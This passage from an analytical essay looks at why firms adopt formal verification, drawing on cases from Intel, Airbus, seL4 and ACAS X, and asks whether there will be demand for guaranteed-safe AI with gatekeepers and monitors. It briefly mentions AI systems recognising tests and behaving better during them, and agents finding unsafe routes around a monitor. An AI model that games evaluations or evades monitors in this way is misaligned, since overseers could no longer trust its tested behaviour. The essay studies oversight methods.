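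Intel's main method of proof is symbolic simulation. Suppose a small circuit outputs input bit a when switch s is on and input bit b when it is off. Ordinary simulation needs eight runs to cover every combination of the three bits. Symbolic simulation uses the letters as inputs instead of 0s and 1s, so a single run produces the formula "(s and a) or (not s and b)", which the tool compares with the specification. The tool builds its model automatically from the code that describes the chip. This model leaves out electrical effects, so Intel still has to test the manufactured chips.

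The project took about 20 person-years. At $200,000 per person-year, that is $4 million, less than 1% of the charge for the division fault. The team was also about the size of a normal testing team, so the proofs may have cost little more than the tests they replaced.

Kaivola and colleagues explain that proof looks like a poor investment if a firm adds it to full testing, because the tests will already have found most of the bugs. Proving only parts of a component also saves little testing. Testers try to cover every situation they can think of, hoping to hit some they haven't thought of, so they would still have to exercise the proved parts. K therefore stays near zero in the decision inequality until the firm is willing to stop coverage testing for the whole component.

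Five bugs got past the proofs. Intel caught two of them in tests of the full chip design. The other three reached the first manufactured chips, fewer than for any other cluster. Intel had to fix them before the chip was ready for production. Kaivola and colleagues attribute three of the five to incorrect specifications and two to proofs that were not finished in time.

In 2018, researchers revealed a more serious omission when they published Spectre, an attack that steals secrets by exploiting how processors guess which instructions to run next. McLellan notes that every modern processor had had this weakness for 20 years. A proof that each operation gives the right answer doesn't cover what an attacker can learn from side effects such as timing.

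Intel continued to use the method. Proving the whole execution cluster, which has since grown to more than 3,000 operations, became routine.

### Airbus's flight software

Since 2002, Airbus has used proofs in place of some unit tests, which check one function of a program at a time. *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software* (Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris) describes the use of these proofs on a critical program for the A380 airliner. Airbus changed only the design phase and the unit checks in its development process.

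*Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, 2009) describes how engineers write a contract for each function during design and later use a tool called Caveat to check the C code against it. If the function calls another, Caveat uses a simplified stand-in for the called function, so each proof stays small. These proofs cover only the program and include no model of how the aircraft flies.

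Airbus did this under the old standard, DO-178B, about nine years before DO-333 set out how to earn certification credit for formal methods. According to the trade magazine Military Embedded Systems, DO-333 documents the A380 work as an example.

Airbus also worked with researchers on Astrée, which uses abstract interpretation to prove that a program never has a run-time error, such as dividing by zero or producing a number too large to store. The main difficulty was false alarms. Souyris and Delmas (2007), in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, write that engineers had to reduce them to zero for safety and industrial reasons. Even at one false alarm per 1,000 lines, engineers would have to investigate 500 of them in a 500,000-line program.

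General-purpose tools raise false alarms on code such as the filters that smooth sensor readings. Suppose a filter calculates each new output as 1.5 times the last output, minus 0.7 times the one before, plus a reading between −1 and 1. If the filter starts at zero, its output never reaches 10, because the two past-output terms partly cancel over time. But a simple analyser records only that past outputs lie between −B and B, so it calculates that the next could be as large as 1.5B + 0.7B + 1 = 2.2B + 1. This is always more than B, so the calculated limit grows at every step until the analyser reports a possible overflow.

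Astrée's developers added a special method for such filters. Souyris and colleagues report that the tool handled 500,000 lines with almost no false alarms on the family of control programs its developers had specialised it for. The analysis allows for any sensor reading within a given range, so it needs no plant model. In 2009, Airbus was still validating this use of Astrée for future projects.

By 2018, cost had become the main reason to extend the use of formal methods. In *Formalise to automate*, Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues (2018) write that verification accounted for about 70% of the cost of developing Airbus's avionics software. They also admit that formal methods had only a limited effect on efficiency up to that point, partly because engineers still wrote their designs informally and had to prepare separate inputs for each tool.

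Airbus had engineers write each function's requirements once, in a formal language. A compiler then turned them into either a proof task or part of a test, so a team could prove the easy functions and test the rest. One function read a hardware status register and reported whether a data transfer had finished, was still running or had failed. The tools proved it correct without human help. For the software component containing that function, people produced 22% of the design, code and verification data, and the tools generated the rest.

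Airbus was introducing a new process, which includes Astrée, on all new avionics software projects, with a target of cutting the cost of design and unit verification by 75%. Half of the team worked for Airbus. Even so, the company was still expanding its use of proof 16 years after it started using it.

Better automation made this easier. *From 80% to 99%* (Correnson, 2017) describes a project with industry to raise the share of proofs that Frama-C, Caveat's successor, completes automatically. If a program needs 10,000 small proofs, raising that share from 80% to 99% leaves engineers with 100 to finish by hand instead of 2,000.

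### HACMS and the seL4 kernel

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) used formal methods to protect vehicles from hackers. Fisher, who started the programme, explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that researchers developed their tools on an open-source quadcopter. Vehicle experts then applied them to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that only Boeing's engineers could work on. Fisher told Big Think that the programme ran for four and a half years and proved parts of the vehicles' software correct.

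One of those parts was seL4, the operating-system kernel whose proof had taken 20 person-years. A kernel controls which programs can use which parts of the computer's memory. If it does this correctly, a hacker who takes over the camera software still can't change the flight commands. By the developers' count, 9 of those person-years went into general tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. They had also designed the kernel and its proof together, which is easier than proving old code correct.

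DARPA hired a red team of professional hackers to attack the vehicles. At the start of the programme, the red team could take control of the quadcopter. After the researchers rebuilt its software, the red team had six weeks and the full source code but could not break in. On the Little Bird, the engineers gave the red team control of the camera software from the start. The hackers could crash that software but could not get from there into the systems that flew the helicopter.

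The contrast between the attacks on the old and new software is good evidence that the new software was harder to hack, though a failed attack is only a test and a better team might have succeeded. The proofs and the attacks concerned security, so a helicopter with perfectly isolated software could still crash if its flight controller were badly designed.

DARPA says the tools have since gone to parts of the US government and to defence and commercial companies, though DARPA sponsored the work. The agency still promotes the approach in *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems*. A foundation now maintains seL4.

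### ACAS X

The FAA is developing ACAS X to replace the collision-avoidance system now on large aircraft. ACAS X tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed, to keep two aircraft from coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues report the hybrid-systems proof that the FAA sponsored in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016).

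The advice comes from a lookup table that divides the possible encounters into more than 29 million regions. The table was far too complex for a direct hybrid proof, so Jeannin and colleagues used KeYmaera X to prove the conditions under which each piece of advice is safe, then checked the table against those conditions.

A simple encounter shows what such a condition looks like. Two aircraft fly level at the same height, straight towards each other, closing at 800 feet per second. One pilot gets an ACAS X advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The pilot may take 5 seconds to react, and then accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity, about 8 ft/s².

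1. Reaching 25 ft/s takes 3.1 seconds, during which the aircraft climbs 39 feet.
2. Climbing the other 61 feet takes 2.4 seconds.
3. The aircraft therefore gains 100 feet in 5 + 3.1 + 2.4 = 10.5 seconds, while the gap shrinks by about 8,400 feet.
4. At that moment the other aircraft must still be more than 500 feet away, so the advice is safe only if the gap is at least about 8,900 feet to begin with.

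The real conditions use symbols instead of numbers, so they cover all speeds and distances, and researchers can reuse them when the FAA changes the table. They also allow for a pilot who climbs faster than necessary. But they assume the other aircraft flies in a straight line at a constant vertical speed. Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens the guarantee.

They then checked the advice at 648 billion points in the table, which took a cluster of computers about eight days. They call this a thorough test rather than a verification, because ACAS X also has to estimate values between the points. The check also assumed perfect sensors.

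In one encounter, the pilot is climbing at 33 ft/s, and another aircraft 600 feet higher is descending at 25 ft/s. They will pass in 20 seconds. If both keep their vertical speeds, the first aircraft will climb 660 feet and the other will descend 500, so they will pass 560 feet apart. But the table's advice is not to climb. A pilot who obeyed at once would level off after climbing about 68 feet, and the other aircraft would descend to 100 feet above the first aircraft's starting height. They would pass only about 32 feet apart, unless ACAS X changed its advice in time.

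When Jeannin and colleagues required each piece of advice to be safe by itself, about 15 billion of the 196 billion points they checked failed. ACAS X could resolve many of these by changing its advice later. When they allowed for one such change, between 32 million and 899 million of 648 billion points failed, depending on how they assumed the pilot would respond. Some of these failures may be harmless, because the proved conditions are stricter than necessary.

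The team passed its findings to the FAA's developers, who had already found the do-not-climb fault by simulation and were correcting it. Jeannin and colleagues present the proof as a way to help the developers find and understand unsafe advice, and don't describe it as a condition of certification. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer criticise earlier analyses for severely restricting how the other aircraft can manoeuvre.

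### Comparing the cases

| Condition | Intel | Airbus | HACMS and seL4 | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact or simple model | Yes, the chip's own code | Yes, the program's own code | Yes, the kernel's own code | Yes, simple equations of motion |
| Stable design | No, but the instruction set changes slowly | Partly, since a change affects few functions | Yes, for the kernel | No, but the proof can be reused |
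| Large loss borne by the firm | Yes | Yes | No, the military bears it | No, the FAA is a public agency |
| Credit or a customer's demand | Partly, since Intel dropped its own tests | Yes, credit under DO-178B | Yes, from DARPA | Yes, from the FAA, but no known credit |
| Automated tool inside the existing workflow | Partly, since people write the invariants | Yes | No, people did much of the proof | No |
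| Mostly discrete, with no plant model | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Having an exact or simple model is the only condition that all four cases clearly meet. For the chips and software, the tools analysed the same code that engineers used to build the product, so the model could hardly be out of date. ACAS X does involve a plant, but a few equations describe its motion well enough to be useful.

Someone was also willing to pay for each proof or to accept it in place of other work. Intel and Airbus paid for their own proofs, which replaced some of their tests. A government agency paid for the HACMS and ACAS X proofs, which are not known to have replaced any testing. This supports the view that most firms see too little benefit in adding a proof to their existing tests.

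A stable design seems less important. Intel's engineers changed the Core i7 constantly, and the verification team reran a selection of proofs every night and all of them every week. But what the processor had to do stayed fairly stable, because each new Intel chip has to run old programs.

The comparison also weakens the argument that industry needs special certification rules before it can adopt formal proof. Intel didn't need a regulator's permission to replace its tests, and Airbus was able to do the same under rules written before DO-333.

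A shortage of skills did not stop Intel either, although Kaivola and colleagues call finding invariants "something of a black art". The effort required can also fall quickly with practice. *Lessons From Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods* (Miller, 2012) describes two microprocessor projects at Rockwell Collins, where Miller worked. The first took 308 hours for each instruction proved correct, and the second took 38. Some of this improvement came from the second processor being simpler and designed to be easy to verify. The first figure also includes the time spent specifying 108 instructions, of which the company's team proved only 11 correct.

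The effect of tools is harder to separate from that of models. Two of Miller's other examples help, because the same company used similar methods on both. One was software that decides which information appears on cockpit screens. It had 16,117 Simulink blocks but used only true-or-false values and short lists of options. The model checker found 98 errors in early versions, and by the end of the project the product's own developers were running it after every design change.

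The other example was software that calculates commands for a drone's six control surfaces. It had only about 2,000 blocks, but they performed nonlinear calculations with decimal numbers. The team had to approximate these numbers, so the results could reveal errors but not rule them out. Miller doubts that product developers would have time to learn such techniques. This program was harder to verify than the larger one, even without a model of the drone's flight, which suggests that the kind of mathematics a hybrid proof needs is still difficult to verify with existing tools.

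Driverless metros fit the same pattern. For line 14 of the Paris metro, which opened in 1998, the company Matra proved safety-critical software correct without having to prove how the trains moved.

These four successes were chosen because they are well known, so they can't establish what caused adoption. That would also require looking at firms that met the same conditions but did not adopt proof. Scania is close to such a case. It makes safety-critical products, most of its trials concerned software with no plant model, and one of its tools worked directly on existing Simulink models, but it failed to introduce formal methods widely. A discrete system and a compatible tool are therefore not enough, though Scania's poor requirements and weekly changes may explain why its outcome differed from the other four.

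Some successes in industry may also go uncounted. Miller argues that when formal methods succeed there, people often give them a new name, such as model-based development, and keep the term "formal methods" for early prototypes. Surveys that ask about "formal methods" could therefore miss people who use them every day. Companies also have less reason than researchers to publicise what they do.

But Miller counts Simulink itself as a formal modelling language, and most engineers use it for simulation. If we counted every Simulink user as a success, we would learn little about how often firms prove anything.

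His argument applies to some closed-loop mathematics. Control engineers routinely prove that a simple model of a controller and its plant is stable, and they call this control theory. The distance formula in the safety standard for industrial robots is also a closed-loop argument, although the engineers who use it wouldn't think of it as a hybrid proof. But these methods usually cover only one mode of operation or one fixed manoeuvre. They don't cover every way software might switch between modes, so they can only partly replace a hybrid-systems proof.

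## What does this history predict about demand for guaranteed-safe AI?

Firms have rarely bought proofs about cars and aircraft, so they may rarely buy proofs about AI systems either. But AI makes proofs easier to write, and its failures may cause larger losses and be harder to prevent by testing. On the other hand, nobody has anything like a plant model for some AI products, such as general-purpose assistants.

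### The framework

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) defines a guaranteed-safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee. Three components produce the guarantee. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier provides a proof, or some other numerical assurance, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

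Each component has a counterpart in hybrid-systems verification:

| Guaranteed-safe AI | Hybrid-systems verification | Example of the car and the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Plant model | Equations for speed and distance, with limits on braking and reaction time |
| Safety specification | Requirement | The car never passes the obstacle |
| Verifier | Proof tool | KeYmaera X |
| AI system | Controller | Whatever chooses between accelerating and braking |

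The verifier can work without analysing the AI. Suppose a neural network drives the car at 20 m/s and outputs a command to accelerate when the obstacle is 42.5 m away. A short program compares this distance with the proved minimum of 42.8 m, blocks the command and brakes. The stopping-distance proof covers any driver that accelerates only when the test allows it, so it holds however complicated the network is. Supporters of the framework call such a program a gatekeeper.

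Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no numerical guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to check. They say that strong guarantees need at least level 8. A hybrid-systems proof fits level 9, where the verifier gives an upper limit on the probability of failure that is certain to hold in the model. Falsification is easier to use on industrial models than proof, but it would fall short because it resembles level 4, where a tool chooses each test based on the responses to earlier ones.

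The definition also requires more of a world model than engineers usually require of a plant model. The world model should cover every future effect of the AI system that matters to the specification. For the car, that means its position, its speed and whatever it might hit. Another of the paper's examples, an AI system that diagnoses diseases and recommends treatment, would need a model of the human body and the patient's environment.

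The paper includes a simple formula for how much an imperfect world model weakens the guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is one in 10,000, this lower bound is 99% for 100 steps but only 37% for 10,000 steps, which a controller acting ten times a second completes in 17 minutes. Someone also has to establish ε, and showing that it is very small would take the same impossible amount of testing that Butler and Finelli calculated for flight software.

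### Are the five obstacles larger or smaller for AI?

The reasons that firms rarely use hybrid-systems proofs apply to AI to different degrees:

| Obstacle | Compared with hybrid-systems verification |
|---|---|
| Tools | Larger for proofs about a big neural network, about equal for checks on its outputs |
| Models and requirements | Larger for open-ended uses, about equal for cars and robots |
| Skills and cost | Smaller |
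| Certification | About equal |
| Benefit | Smaller for society, but less clearly so for the developer |

Proof tools struggle even with small neural networks. In the aerospace comparison by Nejati and colleagues, neither search nor proof determined whether a network with two inputs and one output met its two requirements. Large language models are much larger, with billions of parameters.

One way around this is to replace the network with ordinary code. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark, a co-author of the framework, described an automated method that analyzes a network trained to add numbers and writes a Python program that does the same job. His team then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones that weren't in the network's training data. He called this a toy example.

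Checking a network's outputs avoids having to verify the network itself, but the check has to be fast. In the 2026 competition, CORA needed about two and a half minutes to prove that one planned path was safe for a car. A gatekeeper in a moving car would have a fraction of a second. Simple conditions that engineers prove in advance, like the stopping-distance test, can be checked fast enough, but someone has to find them for each kind of machine.

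**Models and requirements.** Andrew Dickson, a critic of the framework, argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, it would be hard to get accurate enough data about the starting conditions. He says engineers have understood limits like these for decades, and finds it puzzling that leading advocates of formal verification have mostly dismissed them.

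Nora Ammann, another co-author of the framework, answers this criticism in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a world model has to be sound but doesn't have to be exact. For example, a model can put an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the temperature, and a proof that relies only on that limit is still valid. This is the same idea as over-approximation in reachability analysis. It also has the same drawback, because a safe system can't be proved safe if the limits are too loose.

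Suppose a world model allows for a pedestrian who might run at up to 3 m/s in any direction at any moment. Someone standing 2 m from the car's path could be in front of it in two thirds of a second. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² can stop in that time only if it is travelling at 3.3 m/s (12 km/h) or less. Proving the car safe under this model doesn't require a theory of why people step into roads, but the car would have to drive very slowly on every busy street.

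The difficulty is greater when the AI system talks to people. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could build a sound over-approximation of human psychology. They also asked what fraction of economically valuable work AI could still do if it were limited to tasks that a tool can verify. That fraction largely determines the size of the market, and none of the published replies considered here estimates it.

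Dalrymple and colleagues answer more generally that an AI system could seriously endanger humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, so it is reasonable to assume that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This is a fair reply to the objection that the world is too chaotic to model. But a model somewhere inside an AI system is of little use to a firm that needs one its engineers can inspect.

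Requirements become harder to write for similar reasons. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague and that whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives an example from software. A program might send a series of ordinary requests that trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. To prove that this never happens, an engineer would first have to describe every way the program could damage any other system on the internet.

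Language models don't yet solve this problem reliably. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of AI agents, systems that use a language model to choose and carry out a series of actions. On one benchmark, only 25 to 34% of the models' translations from English into a formal planning language had the right meaning, though newer models may do better.

Narrow requirements are much easier to write. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that provably stop working outside a permitted area. A firm could write either requirement without defining harm in general, although it would still have to list the pathogens.

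**Skills and cost** are a smaller obstacle now that language models find, in under an hour, some proofs that took an expert days. But a developer still needs a valid world model, a regulator who gives credit for the proof, and a customer.

Dalrymple and colleagues also expect costs to fall with repetition. A developer has to repeat its safety tests for each new AI system, but it could reuse a specification and a verification method. Suppose a world model and specification cost $50 million, each proof costs $1 million, and the tests that the proof replaces cost $5 million per system. Verification then costs less in total than testing once the developer has built 13 systems. If the developer has to rebuild the model and specification after every five systems, however, verification costs an average of $11 million per system, compared with $5 million for testing.

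World models may need frequent rebuilding because AI systems change the world that the models describe. Dalrymple and colleagues argue against relying on test results, giving the example that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them. That change in behavior would also make a world model of traffic out of date.

Like a firm with a closed-loop proof about an aircraft, an AI developer can't count on certification credit for a proof. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing AI regulations and company commitments require developers to identify and assess risks. Developers often define the thresholds for action in terms of model evaluations, which test what a model can do. Bengio, Russell and Tegmark helped write the guaranteed-safe framework and also helped plan *Singapore Consensus*, so it would probably mention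 any rule that required proofs.

Two of the laws in force in 2026 fit this description. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and how they use outside assessors. A developer could include a proof in either assessment. But neither law specifies which tests a proof could replace, so K, the saving from skipped tests, is close to zero.

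Developers could give proofs more weight in their own safety cases, since they choose what evidence to include. So far, the company commitments that Song and colleagues describe rest on risk assessments and evaluations. There are few signs that customers are asking for anything else, apart from governments that fund research.

**Benefit.** In the inequality ΔP × L + K > C, AI could raise both ΔP, the failures that a proof would prevent but testing wouldn't, and L, the loss from a failure. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing may miss more failures in AI systems, because attackers look for inputs that testers didn't try and a system might recognise a test and behave better during it. They write that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

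But tests of today's agents still find many faults. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark of 2,000 safety test cases on which none of 16 agents scored above 60%. A developer of such an agent can reduce its risk by fixing known failures before paying for proofs that rule out unknown ones.

A larger L also doesn't help if the developer would never pay for the damage. In a large enough catastrophe, even a giant company is like the start-up with a dangerous robot, because it can't pay more than it is worth. If a proof lowers the probability of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, it is worth $1 billion to everyone together but at most $50 million to a developer worth $500 billion.

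C may also be higher than the price of the proof suggests, because a safe system can be less useful. In one study in the review, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents carrying out transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this the "verifier tax". The monitor wasn't a hybrid-systems proof, and nobody has yet repeated the study. If the finding is right, a developer that added such a monitor could lose far more in sales than it spent on verification.

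### The case for weak demand

The history of hybrid-systems verification suggests that developers will rely on testing unless a customer or regulator requires a proof. In the most prominent cases of adoption, either the firm could replace expensive tests with a proof or a government agency paid for the proof. Developers of AI assistants can rarely replace tests with proofs at present, because they have no exact model of what their users and their users' surroundings will do.

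Zac Hatfield-Dodds, then at the AI developer Anthropic, comes closest to a claim about demand in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He broadly supports using AI to write formally verified tools and software, but calls it "uncompetitive" to do this instead of building generally capable AI. If he is right, a developer that sold only verified products would lose customers to one that sold a more capable system with ordinary safety testing.

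Dickson's argument leads to a similar prediction, because a firm is unlikely to pay much for a guarantee about a simplified model. Ammann's reply quotes Dickson's example of the Perseverance spacecraft. The guarantee for its landing on Mars covered only whether the onboard software ran correctly, and nobody proved that the landing would succeed. Guarantees at Airbus and Dassault likewise cover the flight software but not the motion of the aircraft.

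Dickson also writes that most advocates of the framework believe they can guarantee failure rates of 0% for complex AI systems in the physical world. Martinez Suñe replied that this is unfair, because a specification can itself include probabilities of harm. The paper's definition does allow this. But a customer offered a limit of, say, one failure in a million will still ask where the probabilities in the world model came from.

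Firms also have cheaper alternatives to proof. Dantas and colleagues describe runtime monitoring, which checks an agent's actions as it works, as the most mature way to enforce safety rules. In one study, it reduced a household agent's unsafe actions by 65%. Its guarantees cover only single steps or short periods, but people in the car industry were interested in falsification even though it also lacks a full guarantee.

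A survey of AI security experts is consistent with moderate interest. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank areas for investment. Formal verification of security properties ranked ninth for importance, while protocols for auditing AI companies ranked seventh. Formal verification was not in the top six for cost-effectiveness, where standards for red-teaming ranked second.

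Several authors had commercial interests in different results. Three work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, and another co-founded a start-up whose products fit the recommendation on formal verification. The ranking covers only security, and it measures what experts think is important, which may differ from what their employers would buy.

### The case for stronger demand

Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the framework, replied to Dickson in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He agreed that formal methods are not widely used and that this is some evidence of big challenges. But he thought that both the need for them and the technology might soon change, because attackers would become more powerful and AI would become much better at mathematics.

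Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to reach the level of a human PhD at proving theorems by 2026, and predicted that this would "open the floodgates" for safety applications. The forecast about theorem proving has held up well, since language models now prove difficult statements about both software and hybrid systems. There is less evidence of a surge in safety applications, but a few months or years is a short time for firms to change how they build products.

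Kleppmann argued in 2025 that bugs usually cost developers less than proofs, but he predicts that AI will bring formal verification into the mainstream by making proofs cheap. His prediction concerns software, and a database company could benefit from cheap proofs without needing a world model.

Omohundro's goals are closer to this than to a proof about everything an AI system might do. He wants to protect infrastructure from attacks by AI, which would require software without security holes, secure cryptography and hardware that doesn't leak information. He also argues that engineers should design systems so that tools can verify them, instead of trying to verify existing ones. The history supports this argument, since the developers of seL4 designed the program and its proof together, while Scania's engineers struggled to prove old code correct.

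In his talk, Tegmark proposed making it illegal to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) without quantitative safety bounds. He compared this with the rules for medicines, which a company can't sell without evidence about their safety. Such a law would create demand for safety proofs even if every developer expected to lose money on them.

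The comparison with medicines is weaker than it looks, because drug companies meet their obligations mainly with clinical trials, which are a form of testing. A law that set a numerical limit on risk, without saying how to show that a system meets it, might therefore lead developers to run more tests. It would favour proofs only if the limit were too strict for tests to demonstrate, such as one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Even aviation regulators, who use that limit, accept evidence that a firm met a list of objectives.

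Both predictions could be right, but about different products. Critics focus on AI systems that act in the open world, while much of the optimism is about software and hardware, where the code supplies most of the model. Hatfield-Dodds supports verified software, and Omohundro's plans depend on it. They disagree much more about how much verified software would help make advanced AI safe.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

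The nearest thing to a test of demand is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research for the British government. Dalrymple directed it from its launch, and Ammann later took over. The programme originally resembled hybrid-systems verification more closely than most AI safety research does.

The first plan, published in early 2024, was to show that AI with mathematical guarantees could bring economic benefits in safety-critical industries, and to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a gatekeeper. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding calls page lists energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications as possible applications.

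The programme had three parts: mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part, which had a budget of £18 million, nearly a third of the total. Dalrymple explained the decision in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Over the previous year, each leading AI model had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought ordinary commercial development would soon supply many of the abilities the programme had planned to pay for.

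ARIA moved the £18 million into tools. In the interview, Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration, to protect connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. He said the programme changed direction partly because AI might change society sooner than he had expected. It therefore needed results sooner, and feedback comes much faster in information technology. He also wanted tools that would help people supervise AI systems well as those systems take on longer and more complex research and development tasks.

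In 2026, ARIA also cancelled the second phase of its applications work, which would have funded projects on physical and operational systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, existing first-phase projects would run to their planned end, and a few might receive extensions. ARIA said the need was now greatest and most urgent in cybersecurity.

ARIA attributed this decision to the speed of AI progress, and the page reports no failed attempt to find customers, so the decision is not evidence that industry had refused to buy proofs. ARIA also explained that it had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than an open chat service, assuming that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. It concluded that this assumption was false, as developers had gone ahead without waiting for a gatekeeper.

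Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's new thesis, published in May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme therefore aims to make society more resilient to AI, starting with secure software. It still plans to address aircraft, medical devices, industrial processes and other physical systems once the tools improve. This order matches the history of formal proof, which succeeded with chips and software before it made much progress with machines.

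Ammann also treats adoption as an open problem. She writes that a proof is worth only as much as "the set of parties willing to act on it". A regulator who receives a proof from a manufacturer, for example, needs good reason to believe it describes the product on sale. Part of the programme's budget goes to questions like this, which most developers of hybrid-systems tools left to their users.

ARIA is now paying for proofs directly. Its £20 million call for proposals in cybersecurity, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offers three to six teams about £2.5 to £3.5 million each to build security-critical software and use AI to help prove its main properties. In each eight-week cycle, a team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, independent attackers spend a week trying to break it, and the last week is for reviewing the results and choosing a harder target.

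The attackers test the proofs because a correct proof can rest on a specification that omits a real method of attack. DARPA's HACMS programme tested its proofs in a similar way. ARIA chose pure software partly because engineers can, in principle, describe every way an attacker could reach it through a network, whereas nobody can describe a road or a patient that completely.

The first cycle was due to start on 1 September 2026 and end in late October, so it has no results yet. The projects can run until November 2027. ARIA says the programme's "ultimate test of success" is the adoption of verified components by infrastructure operators and similar users.

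ARIA estimates that a robust defence against purely digital attacks would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year worldwide. The figure is rough, since it rests on an older estimate of the total cost of cybercrime and an assumption that 30 to 40% of it involves such attacks. It also doesn't measure demand, because the losses fall on millions of organisations and the firm that writes vulnerable software usually pays for only a small part of them.

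There is little evidence from industrial customers. One first-phase team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. ARIA says the team is working with industrial partners on products that could cut costs and deliver more drugs on time, but it doesn't name the partners or say whether they are paying. The interviews suggest that people in the industry were willing to discuss the idea, but they don't show that a drug company would choose a guaranteed system over a cheaper one without guarantees.

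On the supply side, the programme looks much like the hybrid-systems field. Universities lead 16 of the 22 theory projects that ARIA lists. The new funding for tools could help maintain them, but only until the programme ends in late 2027. Ammann lists the upkeep of the open-source tools after that date among the unanswered questions.

### Signs to look for

Over the next few years, several observations could help to separate the two predictions:

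| What to watch | Would favour weak demand | Would favour stronger demand |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Public agencies fund most of the proofs | Firms pay with their own money and renew |
| Rules | Regulators and auditors keep asking for evaluations and monitoring | A regulator accepts a proof in place of named tests, or sets a risk limit that tests can't demonstrate |
| Developers' safety cases | Proofs are missing or appear only as an extra | A developer would not release a system without the proof |
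| ARIA's components | Operators stop using them when the funding ends | Operators keep them in service and pay for updates |
| Physical systems | Proofs stay within software and chips | Firms prove closed-loop requirements and keep the proofs up to date |
| Usefulness | Gatekeepers block so much that customers switch them off | Customers accept the limits in return for the guarantee |

Public announcements will be a poor guide to most of these. A developer can publish a proof about a small component for publicity while still basing its decisions on tests. It would mean more if a developer replaced a set of expensive tests with a proof, as Intel did for part of its processor, since that would show it trusted the proof enough to rely on it.

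A rapid increase in verified software would support Kleppmann's prediction but would be weak evidence of demand for world models. The closest test of that demand would be whether companies that use AI to control robots, vehicles or power grids pay for proofs that cover the machine and its surroundings. If proofs cost only a few dollars to write and these companies still don't buy them, the cost of writing them was not the main obstacle.
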